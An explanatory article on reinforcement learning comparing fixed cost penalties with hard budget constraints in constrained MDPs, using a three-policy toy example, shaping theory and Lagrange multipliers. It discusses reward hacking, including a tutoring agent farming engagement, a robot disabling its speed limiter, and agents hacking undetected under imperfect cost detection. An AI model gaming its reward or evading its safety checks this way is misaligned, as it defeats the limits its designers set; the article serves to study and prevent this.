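# Fixed cost penalties and hard constraints in reinforcement learning: why a single weighted reward does not guarantee that a limit is kept

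## Rewards, costs and budgets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. The designer chooses the reward, but often also wants to keep a second quantity below some limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a government that wants to slow the spread of a virus without wrecking the economy.

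Designers commonly write such a limit into the problem in one of two ways. They can multiply the unwanted quantity by a fixed penalty weight and subtract the result from the reward, so that the agent works with a single score. Or they can leave the reward alone and require the agent to maximize it while keeping the unwanted quantity below a set number. The two methods are interchangeable under some conditions, but in general a fixed penalty weight does not guarantee that the agent keeps to the limit.

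### States, policies and returns

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent also receives a reward r(s, a). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state.

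To compare policies one needs a single number for each. The standard choice is the discounted return, the expected sum of rewards over time, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1:

J_r(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

E_π is the average over the episodes that π produces, where an episode is one run from start to finish. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

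### Reward hacking

An agent can earn a high reward without doing what the designer wants if the reward measures something else. In *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) simulated a program that teaches Python. At each step the tutor picked one of eight actions, ranging from an undemanding "Encourage" to a demanding "Challenge". "Encourage" raised engagement by up to 0.8, more than any other action, and taught nothing. When rewarded only for keeping pupils engaged, the tutor relied heavily on encouragement, hints and simple explanations, and collected a great deal of reward while its pupils learned very little. Assuming that encouragement teaches nothing makes the mechanism easy to see, but Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that it is a deliberate worst case. Real encouragement can keep a struggling pupil going.

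This is generally called reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a baseline policy, to separate reasonable proxies from rewards that were never any good. Under their definition, hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the baseline policy does.

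Both definitions refer to a true reward, which the designer may be unable to write down. A simpler definition is enough for discussing limits. Olukola and Rahimi count a tutor with high reward as hacking if it violates the safety conditions and as effective if it does not. Similarly, a hacking policy here is one that scores high on the written reward through conduct the designer meant to exclude, and incurs high cost.

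### Costs and the constrained problem

Cost is a second signal, c(s, a), which the designer writes so that it is high for the unwanted conduct. The discounted cost of a policy has the same form as its return:

J_c(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

The designer then picks a budget d that J_c must not exceed. Maximising J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and treat it as the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget, but one is enough here. A policy whose discounted cost is within the budget is feasible, and the feasible policy with the highest return is the constrained optimum.

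The budget applies to a discounted total. With γ = 0.99, an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted cost of 100, so a budget of 5 allows roughly one costly step in twenty if the costly steps are evenly spread. The budget limits the average over episodes, so a single episode can exceed it. Stricter limits exist, such as one that must hold at every step.

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a good reward to specifying good constraints and weights. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to penalties. If c does not measure the conduct that the designer wants to exclude, neither a penalty on c nor a budget for c will do much to prevent it. Comparing the two approaches only makes sense if c measures roughly the right thing.

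### Three policies

A small example shows how a fixed cost penalty and a hard constraint can give different results. Each episode lasts one step, so discounting has no effect and a policy's return is its average reward. The budget is 0.25, and the agent can choose from three policies.

| Policy | Reward (J_r) | Cost (J_c) | Within the budget of 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| hack | 1 | 1 | no |
| compromise | 0.9 | 0.5 | no |
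| safe | 0.6 | 0 | yes |

*MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026), a second paper on tutoring, has a one-step test with the same numbers for hack and safe, where the safe action is called "prog". In tutoring terms, the hack action only entertains, the safe action only teaches, and the compromise action does some of each.

Taken singly, safe is the only feasible policy. It earns 0.6 and leaves the whole budget unspent. The agent can do better with a mixture, a policy that picks one of several policies at random at the start of an episode. The return of a mixture is the weighted average of the returns, and likewise for the cost. An even mixture of compromise and safe has

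reward 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

cost 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25

which uses up the budget exactly. Mixing hack with safe is less efficient: the budget allows hack in a quarter of the episodes, and the reward comes to 0.7.

No mixture beats 0.75. Suppose the agent picks hack with probability h, compromise with probability m, and safe otherwise. Its reward is 0.6 + 0.4h + 0.3m and its cost is h + 0.5m. A little rearranging gives

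reward = 0.6 + 0.6 × cost − 0.2h

With the cost at most 0.25, the reward is at most 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. The agent reaches 0.75 only if it never chooses hack and uses the whole budget on compromise. The only constrained optimum is therefore an even mixture of compromise and safe.

In a constrained problem, the best policy is often randomised. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which randomising beats every deterministic policy that meets the constraint. An ordinary MDP, by contrast, always has an optimal deterministic policy. Because the budget limits only the average cost, single episodes can exceed it. In the two-state example, half of the episodes under the constrained optimum cost 0.5, twice the budget.

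### Two things called reward shaping

The alternative to the constraint is to fold the cost into the score. The designer fixes a number α, the penalty coefficient, and asks for the policy that maximises the shaped objective:

J_r(π) − αJ_c(π)

Both terms are expected discounted sums, so this is the same as the ordinary return for the single reward r − αc. Any standard training algorithm can optimize it without modification, which is much of its appeal. In the example, the scores are 1 − α for hack, 0.9 − 0.5α for compromise and 0.6 for safe, none of which includes the budget d.

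*MC-CPO* calls this fixed linear penalty "reward shaping", but the term also refers to an older technique with a different purpose, and a well-known theorem about that technique does not apply to the fixed penalty. The older technique is meant to help the agent learn faster. In many tasks rewards are rare, perhaps given only at the goal, and an agent learns slowly without feedback. The designer therefore adds an extra term F to the reward R. As Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent trains on R + F, but the designer still judges it on R alone. Ideally, F speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

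A carelessly designed extra reward can change which policy is best. The standard example comes from Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a simpler example with a line of states, where each step has a reward of −1 and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent can gain 1 per round trip forever by moving back and forth, which is better than reaching the goal.

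Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of F that avoids this. Give every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and for a move from s to s′ add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that gains from moving to a higher potential then pays when it moves back. In Klassen's line of states a step back now loses 3 as well as the usual 1, and the round trip costs 2 instead of earning 1. The general argument is short, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, set it out for whole episodes. When one adds up the discounted shaping terms along any path of T steps, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the ends survive:

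Σ_t γ^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ(s_0), whatever the agent does. All policies that start from the same state gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking and the best policy do not change.

A cost penalty, unlike a potential-based term, is meant to change which policy is optimal. A designer who subtracts αc thinks the best policy for r alone is the wrong one. In the three-policy example, a potential-based term adds the same −Φ(s_0) to hack, compromise and safe, so hack keeps its lead of 0.4 over safe under any potential. The cost penalty subtracts α from hack, half of α from compromise and nothing from safe. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the MDP, any added term that is not potential-based may lead the agent to a policy that is suboptimal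 for the original reward. That is a risk when the term is meant only to help the agent learn, but it is the intended effect of a cost penalty.

The two senses of "shaping" are sometimes confused. *MC-CPO* cites policy-invariance results as a reason to doubt that shaping alone can remove the incentive to exploit a reward, but those results apply to potential-based terms, not to the linear penalty the paper later tests. Its better argument, which does apply to cost penalties, is that a single score trades reward against cost, so hacking may remain optimal when the reward outweighs the penalty.

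### What "guarantee" can mean

Olukola and Rahimi conclude in *MC-CPO* that the penalty "does not guarantee satisfaction of the discounted cost constraints". Whether they are right depends on which of at least three meanings of "guarantee" is used.

One can require only feasibility, meaning that the policy with the highest J_r − αJ_c has a cost within the budget. Whether this holds depends on α. With α = 1, the scores in the example are 0 for hack, 0.4 for compromise and 0.6 for safe, so safe scores highest, and it is feasible. With α = 0, there is no penalty and hack scores highest.

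On a stricter reading, the winning policy should be the constrained optimum, not just any policy within the budget. The penalty with α = 1 fails this test because Safe earns 0.6 when 0.75 was available, so the designer keeps the limit but gives up 0.15 of reward. That loss may not matter to someone who cares only about the limit, but it probably will to someone who chose a budget of 0.25 because a cost of 0.25 was acceptable.

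Neither reading covers training. A score determines which policy is best, but a learning algorithm may never find that policy. Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking with this in mind, because one cannot assume that agents will find an optimal policy. Potential-based shaping gives unusually clear evidence of the problem, since a theorem guarantees that it doesn't change which policy is best, and any remaining trouble must therefore come from learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily without changing the best policy.

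Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured effects of this kind in small grid worlds. In one, stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. Their potentials were negative away from the goal and, as the theorem requires, zero wherever an episode ends, including in lava. With a potential based on straight-line distance, an agent halfway to the goal received a shaping reward of about +0.5 for stepping into lava, compared with about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode these differences cancel, and lava is never the best choice. But early in training, this potential more than doubled the number of deaths. In a second grid world, without lava, some runs with a shortest-path potential and a narrow field of view got stuck in loops and never learned the task.

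A cost penalty does not guarantee that training will find the best policy. In the example, setting α = 1 makes choosing safe the best policy, but whether an agent that starts by choosing hack ever switches to safe depends on the algorithm as well as on α. A CMDP doesn't guarantee this either, because an algorithm still has to find its constrained optimum. A training run that ends over budget is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the penalty was the wrong formulation.

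## What a fixed penalty selects, and when it selects the hacking policy

Even if training finds the policy with the highest shaped objective, J_r − αJ_c, that policy may exceed the budget d. The objective does not include d, so the same policy maximizes it whatever the budget is. That policy's cost depends on the rewards and costs available in the environment, and a designer who fixes α without knowing those cannot be sure the cost will be below d. If hacking earns enough reward, the hacking policy maximizes the objective.

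### A score without the budget

With α = 0.4, the scores in the three-policy example are 0.6 for hack, 0.7 for compromise and 0.6 for safe. The agent therefore chooses compromise, whose cost of 0.5 is twice the budget of 0.25. With a budget of 0.5, compromise would have been the constrained optimum. With a budget of 0.75, it would have been feasible but slightly suboptimal, because an even mixture of hack and compromise costs 0.75 and earns 0.95. The agent chooses compromise in all three cases because its score doesn't depend on the budget.

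One can write the penalty as α(J_c − d), which seems to bring the budget in. But

J_r − α(J_c − d) = J_r − αJ_c + αd

and the last term is the same for every policy. With α = 0.4 and d = 0.25, it adds 0.1 to all three scores and leaves their order alone, just as a potential-based term does. (A penalty on the excess alone, which is zero for any policy within the budget, does depend on d, but that is a different formula.) Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, describe the fixed weighted score as "agnostic to the prescribed constraint level".

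The budget is an amount of cost, while the coefficient is the amount of reward that makes up for one unit of cost. To convert a budget into a coefficient, the designer would have to know how much reward the agent could gain by going over the budget, which usually nobody knows before training. Ramirez and colleagues compare the coefficient with an ordinary training setting such as the learning rate. A poor coefficient can mean that training solves the wrong problem, whereas a poor learning rate usually means a worse solution to the right one.

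An older theorem identifies the problem that the agent does solve. Everett proved it in 1963, in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. Applied to policies, it states that the winner under a fixed penalty has the highest return of all policies that cost no more than it does. The proof takes one line. Let w be the winner and π any policy that costs no more than w. Since w scores at least as high as π,

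J_r(w) − J_r(π) ≥ α(J_c(w) − J_c(π)) ≥ 0

so π cannot earn more than w. The argument makes no assumption about how the policies work, so it covers neural networks as well as small tables. A fixed penalty therefore always solves some constrained problem, namely the one whose budget equals the winner's own cost. With α = 0.4 the agent solves the problem with a budget of 0.5, and the designer wanted the one with a budget of 0.25.

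Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution. That holds only if someone checks the winner's cost against the intended limit, since the limit plays no part in finding the winner. In *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) describe guessing a coefficient, finding the winner, comparing its cost with the limit, and repeating until the two are close enough. They add that for many practical problems no coefficient hits the limit exactly.

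### The frontier

Plotting each policy's cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis helps show which budget a given α corresponds to. Safe is at (0, 0.6), compromise at (0.5, 0.9) and hack at (1, 1). A mixture of two policies lies on the line segment between their points. The points that the agent can reach therefore form a convex set, meaning that the segment between any two of them stays inside the set.

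This is also true when episodes are long and the agent makes many decisions, though it is harder to see. The usual proof relies on the occupancy measure of a policy, the discounted share of its time that it spends taking action a in state s:

ν_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that the return is a weighted sum of these shares,

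(1 − γ) J_r(π) = Σ_{s,a} ν_π(s, a) r(s, a)

and the discounted cost is the same sum with c in place of r.

Not every list of shares is possible, since an agent can only spend time in states that it reaches. The shares must be non-negative, and they must balance in every state:

Σ_a ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ν(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. The left side is the time spent in s. The right side accounts for starting in s and for arriving there from another step. Any list of shares that meets these conditions belongs to some policy, whose probability of taking action a in state s is ν(s, a) divided by the total share of s.

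All the conditions are linear, so if two lists of shares satisfy them, so does any weighted average of the two. Occupancy measures therefore form a convex set, and because reward and cost are linear in the shares, the attainable pairs of cost and reward do too. The agent can therefore get the same cost and reward as a mixture of policies by choosing actions at random in individual states, instead of choosing one policy at random at the start of each episode.

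When there are finitely many states and actions, the attainable set is a polygon. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, show that its corners are deterministic policies for discounted problems that can start in any state. Neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action for only one state. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove a similar result for long-run averages. They apply it to a sensor that must save energy by transmitting only some of the time. Each corner of the frontier in this problem is a threshold rule for when to transmit.

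The frontier is the upper edge of the polygon, the highest return attainable at each level of cost. In the three-policy example it has two straight pieces. From safe to compromise, reward rises by 0.3 while cost rises by 0.5, a slope of 0.6. From compromise to hack, reward rises by only 0.1 for the same increase in cost, a slope of 0.2. The line from safe to hack runs below both pieces, so mixing those two policies gives less reward than the frontier at the same cost. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) makes the general point that only mixtures of neighbouring policies stay on the frontier.

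The slope of the frontier never increases as cost rises, so each additional unit of cost adds no more reward than the one before it. If the slope did increase at some point, a mixture of the policies on either side would earn more reward at the same cost, and that point would not be on the frontier.

The coefficient can now be read as a slope. All policies with the same score m lie on the line

reward = m + α × cost

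which has slope α. To find the winner, slide this line upwards until it is about to leave the polygon. It leaves at a corner where the frontier is steeper than α on the left and flatter than α on the right. On the left of that corner, each unit of cost buys more reward than the penalty takes away, so the agent keeps spending. On the right it buys less, so the agent stops.

All this assumes that randomising is acceptable. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives medical treatment as a case where it may not be. Without mixtures, the frontier can have dents, and no weight selects a policy that sits in one. The survey adapts an example from a 1982 paper by White, in which three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two objectives. Neither of the first two actions beats the balanced action, (1, 1), on both objectives. But with weights that add up to 1, the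 balanced action always scores 1, while the better of the other two scores at least 1.5. A designer who wants some reward on both objectives every time therefore cannot get it by choosing weights.

### Raising the coefficient

The slopes of the two pieces, 0.2 and 0.6, are the values of α at which the winner changes.

| Penalty coefficient α | Winner | Return | Cost | Within the budget of 0.25? |
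|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | hack | 1 | 1 | no |
| between 0.2 and 0.6 | compromise | 0.9 | 0.5 | no |
| above 0.6 | safe | 0.6 | 0 | yes |

In the middle row (α = 0.4), the agent no longer chooses the hack, but the policy it chooses still has a cost of twice the budget. A designer who looks only for the hack will wrongly conclude that the penalty has worked.

Whether that is a failure depends on what the designer meant by 0.4. If one unit of cost does as much harm as 0.4 units of reward do good, compromise is the right answer, and a limit of 0.25 would only prevent it. Ramirez and colleagues accept this. They recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold, and criticize them only for requirements that are not negotiable. The problem arises when the designer wants a limit and uses the exchange rate as a substitute for it.

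Raising the coefficient never makes the winner more costly. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved this for long-run averages, and the reasoning is the same for discounted totals. Let w win at α and w′ win at a larger coefficient α′. Then w scores at least as high as w′ at α, and w′ scores at least as high as w at α′. Adding the two inequalities gives

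(α′ − α)(J_c(w) − J_c(w′)) ≥ 0

so w′ costs no more than w. It earns no more either: by Everett's theorem, w has the highest return of all policies that cost no more than it does, and w′ is one of them.

The designer can therefore search for a suitable α, raising it if the cost is too high and lowering it if the agent is too cautious. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with a neural network in which at least half of the weights had to be zero. They started with one coefficient that left 25 per cent of the weights in use and another that left 85 per cent, then repeatedly halved the interval between them. They reached a satisfactory network after five steps, each of which required training again.

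The search can also fail to settle on the budget. In the three-policy example, as α rises, the winning policy's cost drops from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, skipping the budget of 0.25. A designer who keeps halving the interval will close in on α = 0.6, with the compromise policy winning just below that value and the safe policy just above it. At exactly 0.6, these two policies and all their mixtures tie.

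### When hacking stays optimal

Let h be a hacking policy with the highest return of any policy. Without a penalty it wins. With a penalty it still wins, or ties for first place, if for every other policy π

J_r(h) − αJ_c(h) ≥ J_r(π) − αJ_c(π)

which rearranges to

α(J_c(h) − J_c(π)) ≤ J_r(h) − J_r(π)

The right side is never negative, because no policy earns more than h. If π costs as much as h or more, the left side is zero or negative, and the inequality holds for every α. Only cheaper policies can displace h, and for those one can divide by the difference in cost:

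α ≤ (J_r(h) − J_r(π)) / (J_c(h) − J_c(π))

The fraction is the reward that the agent gives up per unit of cost saved when it switches from the hacking policy h to π. The hacking threshold is the smallest such fraction over all policies with lower cost than h, and h stays optimal as long as α is no larger than this threshold.

In the three-policy example, switching from hack to compromise lowers reward by 0.1 and cost by 0.5, a ratio of 0.2. Switching from hack to safe lowers reward by 0.4 and cost by 1, a ratio of 0.4. The threshold is the smaller ratio, 0.2, which is also the slope of the last piece of the frontier. Mixtures cannot lower it, since the ratio for a mixture lies between the ratios of its parts.

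If hack and safe are the only policies, as in the one-step test in *MC-CPO*, the threshold is 0.4. Olukola and Rahimi warn about a reward that "dominates" the penalty, which happens when leaving the hack gives up more than α of reward for each unit of cost saved. Their warning is correct in general, but the numbers in their one-step test do not illustrate it. The smaller of the two coefficients in their penalty is 0.5, which gives hack a score of 0.5 and safe a score of 0.6, so the penalty makes safe optimal.

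A coefficient large enough to stop the agent from choosing hack can still be too small to keep it within the budget. If hack and safe are the only policies, any coefficient above 0.4 does both. If compromise is also available, the agent abandons hack at 0.2 but meets the budget only above 0.6.

A penalty that works in testing can therefore fail when the agent discovers a new policy. Suppose a designer who knows only of the hack and safe policies sets α = 0.5, and finds that safe scores 0.6 and hack scores 0.5. Later the agent discovers compromise, which scores 0.65, and switches to it. Its cost rises from 0 to 0.5, although the designer has changed neither the reward nor the penalty. Under a constraint with a budget of 0.25, the same discovery would change the best policy from a mixture of hack and safe to a mixture of compromise and safe. The return would rise from 0.7 to 0.75, and the cost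 would stay at 0.25.

### Three ways to raise the threshold

The threshold of 0.4 between the hacking policy and the safe policy comes from one set of rewards and costs. Fairly ordinary changes to the environment can raise it greatly.

The simplest is a change of scale. Multiplying every reward by k multiplies the reward the agent gives up by k but leaves the cost it avoids unchanged, so the threshold becomes 0.4k. With k = 10, hack earns 10 and safe earns 6. A coefficient of 1, which used to favour safe by 0.6 to 0, now favours hack by 9 to 6. A designer who switches from counting revenue in dollars to cents would need a coefficient 100 times as large to get the same behaviour. Li and colleagues describe the same problem for weighted objectives in general, where an objective with a much larger scale than the others can dominate the total even with a small weight.

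The change of scale can also arise in a realistic task. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced simulated environments for testing safe reinforcement learning, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fixed fine for each collision. If the pay per trip is high enough, driving recklessly and paying the fines can be the better strategy, so a fine that is adequate at one rate of pay may be too low at a higher one.

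*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports this kind of sensitivity in experiments with fixed coefficients. Satisfying the constraint took a larger coefficient in domains where the agent reached a high value. In domains where the agent reached a relatively low value, the same coefficients could produce drastically different behaviour, often severely suboptimal. High returns matter only indirectly, because the differences between policies tend to grow with them. Adding 100 to the rewards of both hack and safe leaves the gap between them at 0.4 and the threshold unchanged.

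The threshold also rises when one violation has lasting benefits. Suppose that an agent can break a rule once, at a cost of 1, and then collect 0.4 more reward than before at every step from then on. A delivery robot that disables its own speed limiter would be in this position, if the designer charges for the act of disabling it and not for the speeding afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the discounted gain is

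0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.4 / (1 − 0.99) = 40

and the discounted cost is still 1. It takes an α above 40 to make breaking the rule unprofitable, 100 times the one-step threshold, although the gain on any single step is no larger than before. With γ = 0.999 the figure would be 400.

The threshold depends heavily on how long the benefit lasts. It is about 3.8 if the benefit ends after ten steps and about 25 if it ends after a hundred. If the agent must incur the cost of 1 again at every step to keep the benefit, gain and cost grow together and the threshold returns to 0.4. A designer who looks only at single steps cannot tell these cases apart. Breaking the rule at a later step does not change the threshold, because discounting shrinks the gain and the cost by the same factor.

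Imperfect detection has a similar effect. Suppose hack does its full harm every time, but the cost signal registers it only with probability p. The expected measured cost of hack is then p instead of 1, while the agent still gives up 0.4 in reward by avoiding it. The threshold for α therefore rises to 0.4/p, which is 4 when p is 0.1 and 40 when p is 0.01.

These effects multiply. If rewards are ten times as large, the benefit lasts forever at γ = 0.99, and the chance of detection is one in ten, the threshold is 0.4 × 10 × 100 × 10 = 4,000. A large enough coefficient still exists, but nobody would find it from the original example.

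### The constraint under the same changes

Rewards do not appear in the constraint J_c(π) ≤ d, so changing them cannot make an infeasible policy feasible. If the designer multiplies all rewards in the three-policy example by ten, the constrained optimum is still an even mixture of compromise and safe with a cost of 0.25, but it earns 7.5 instead of 0.75. A policy that breaks a rule at the first step of every episode has a discounted cost of 1, so a budget of 0.25 excludes it whether the agent gains 0.4 or 40 from the violation.

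Rewards still determine which feasible policy is best, and a more profitable violation gives the agent more reason to use up its budget. But rewards don't affect the size of the budget. In the car example, OpenAI proposes that the designer choose an acceptable collision rate and then adjust the fine until the car meets it. If the pay per trip doubles, the designer has to change the fine to keep the car within the same acceptable rate.

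Imperfect detection, by contrast, also affects the constraint, because the constraint depends on the same cost signal. If the signal registers half of all violations, compromise has a measured cost of 0.25, which equals the budget, so the agent can choose it in every episode at a true cost of 0.5. If the signal registers a quarter or less, the measured cost of hack is also within the budget. Hack has the highest reward, so it becomes the constrained optimum, and the agent hacks in every episode while appearing to keep to the limit.

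A fixed penalty can do better than the constraint in this situation. If the detection rate p is 0.1, the measured costs of hack and compromise are 0.1 and 0.05. A coefficient of 7 then gives scores of 0.3 for hack, 0.55 for compromise and 0.6 for safe, so the agent chooses safe, whereas under the constraint it would choose hack. A designer who knows p can correct either method by dividing the coefficient by p or multiplying the budget by p. Here the corrected budget would be 0.025 in measured cost, which again allows a true cost of 0.25. Without an estimate of p, the designer cannot tell how strict either the coefficient or the budget is.

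## Why the correct coefficient is still not enough

Suppose the designer knows all the rewards and costs in advance and can work out the right coefficient. In the three-policy example with a budget of 0.25, that coefficient is 0.6, the slope of the frontier at a cost of 0.25. An agent trained with α = 0.6 may still choose compromise, which exceeds the budget, because it ties for the highest score. If the agent is not allowed to randomise, the best feasible policy may score lower than some other policy under every coefficient.

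### A tie at the optimal multiplier

When a weight on cost belongs to a particular constrained problem, mathematicians call it a Lagrange multiplier and write it λ. It appears in the score with the budget included:

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

A feasible policy costs no more than d, so it scores at least as much as it earns. The highest score of any policy is therefore an upper bound on what the constrained optimum can earn. The optimal multiplier, λ*, is the value of λ that makes this bound as low as possible. With a budget of 0.25 the scores are

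hack: 1 − 0.75λ

compromise: 0.9 − 0.25λ

safe: 0.6 + 0.25λ

The highest of the three scores falls until λ reaches 0.6 and then rises, so λ* = 0.6. Compromise and safe both score 0.75 there, which equals the constrained optimum's return. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) cites a theorem that the lowest bound equals the constrained optimum's return in CMDPs generally. (The usual proofs assume that some policy costs strictly less than the budget.) The constrained optimum is therefore always among the top-scoring policies at λ*, because its score is at least its return and no policy scores higher than that return.

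But other policies can score as high as the constrained optimum, which here is the even mixture of compromise and safe. At a coefficient of 0.6, compromise, safe and all their mixtures tie, so the score gives the agent no reason to prefer the even mixture. The coefficient would also be 0.6 for any other budget between 0 and 0.5.

*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls it the "scalarization fallacy" to think that one can find the optimal multipliers, fold the costs into a single reward and solve the resulting ordinary MDP. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the same warning about any fixed multiplier, even the optimal one.

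*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 post by Csaba Szepesvári, compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does, so knowing his strategy doesn't tell her how to play. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. She can avoid being exploited only by playing all three moves equally often.

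In the three-policy example, suppose an opponent could reset λ to lower the agent's score. Against compromise, the opponent would raise λ, and the score of 0.9 − 0.25λ would fall without limit. Against safe, the opponent would set λ to 0, and the score would drop to 0.6. The even mixture scores 0.75 for every λ because its cost equals the budget. Among the policies that tie at 0.6, the constrained optimum is the one with a cost of exactly 0.25, but a fixed score leaves out this condition. A designer can check the condition by hand and mix policies until it holds, but this requires the budget, which the coefficient was supposed to replace.

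### Why a limit can require randomness

Szepesvári's post includes an example with two states, left and right. In the left state the agent can stay, which has a reward and a cost of 0, or move right, which has a reward and a cost of 1. In the right state it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, which counts as a credit. The budget is 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, γ is also 0, so only the first step counts. (The post itself uses a second reward that must not fall below 0, which is the same limit with the sign reversed.)

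Ding and colleagues work through the case in which the agent starts on the left with probability 3/4. Let p be the probability that it stays when it is on the left. Then

J_r = 3/4 × (1 − p) + 1/4

J_c = 3/4 × (1 − p) − 1/4

To keep the cost at or below 0, the agent can move right at most a third of the time. Moving right earns more reward than staying, so the constrained optimum is to stay with probability p = 2/3, which earns 1/2. Without randomising, the most the agent can earn within the limit is 1/4, by always staying. Always moving right earns 1, but its cost of 1/2 exceeds the limit.

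A single weighted reward subtracts λ times the cost from the original reward. On the left, moving then scores 1 − λ and staying scores 0, so the agent always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if λ is above 1. At λ* = 1, every value of p scores the same. The designer also cannot work out the best p from λ*. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6, the best p is 1/3 instead of 2/3, but λ* is still 1.

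The tie can occur even when the agent takes the future into account. With γ = 1/4 and a probability of 7/9 of starting on the left, Ding and colleagues find that the only optimal policy without memory is to toss a fair coin. But once γ reaches 1/2, the later credits offset the cost of moving, and the agent can always move right.

An ordinary MDP never requires the agent to act at random. The value of choosing at random between two actions is an average of their values, so always taking the better action does at least as well. With a budget, always taking the better action may exceed the limit. On the graph of cost and reward, the budget cuts the polygon along a vertical line. In the three-policy example, this creates a new corner at a cost of 0.25 and a reward of 0.75. No deterministic policy lies at this corner, unlike at the original ones.

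Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this contrast to explain why policies often tie for the highest weighted reward. Fixing the weight at λ* gives an ordinary MDP, which has at least one deterministic optimal policy. The solution to the constrained problem is also optimal for this MDP. If that solution has to randomise, it differs from the deterministic policy, so at least two policies are optimal.

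At least one of the policies with the highest score must then exceed the budget. The constrained optimum can be written as a mixture of deterministic policies. The mixture's score is an average of their scores, so it can equal the highest score only if every policy in the mixture has that score. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) proves this for a related problem with limits on the probability of failure. If every policy in the mixture were within the budget, the one with the highest return would have at least as high a return as the mixture, and the agent would not need to randomise. So one of these highest-scoring policies exceeds the budget. In the three-policy example it is compromise, and in Szepesvári's it is the policy that always moves right.

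The problem does not arise for some budgets. Moskovitz and colleagues mention limits close to the lowest or highest attainable value, where a single signal dominates and solving an ordinary MDP gives nearly the right answer. In the three-policy example with a budget of 0, the safe policy is the constrained optimum, and any coefficient above 0.6 makes it the only optimal policy for the weighted reward.

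### How many states need it

The agent may have to randomise, but usually in only a few states. In the theory of CMDPs that Altman set out, a problem with n constraints has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves this for long-run averages, and *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a version for discounted totals.

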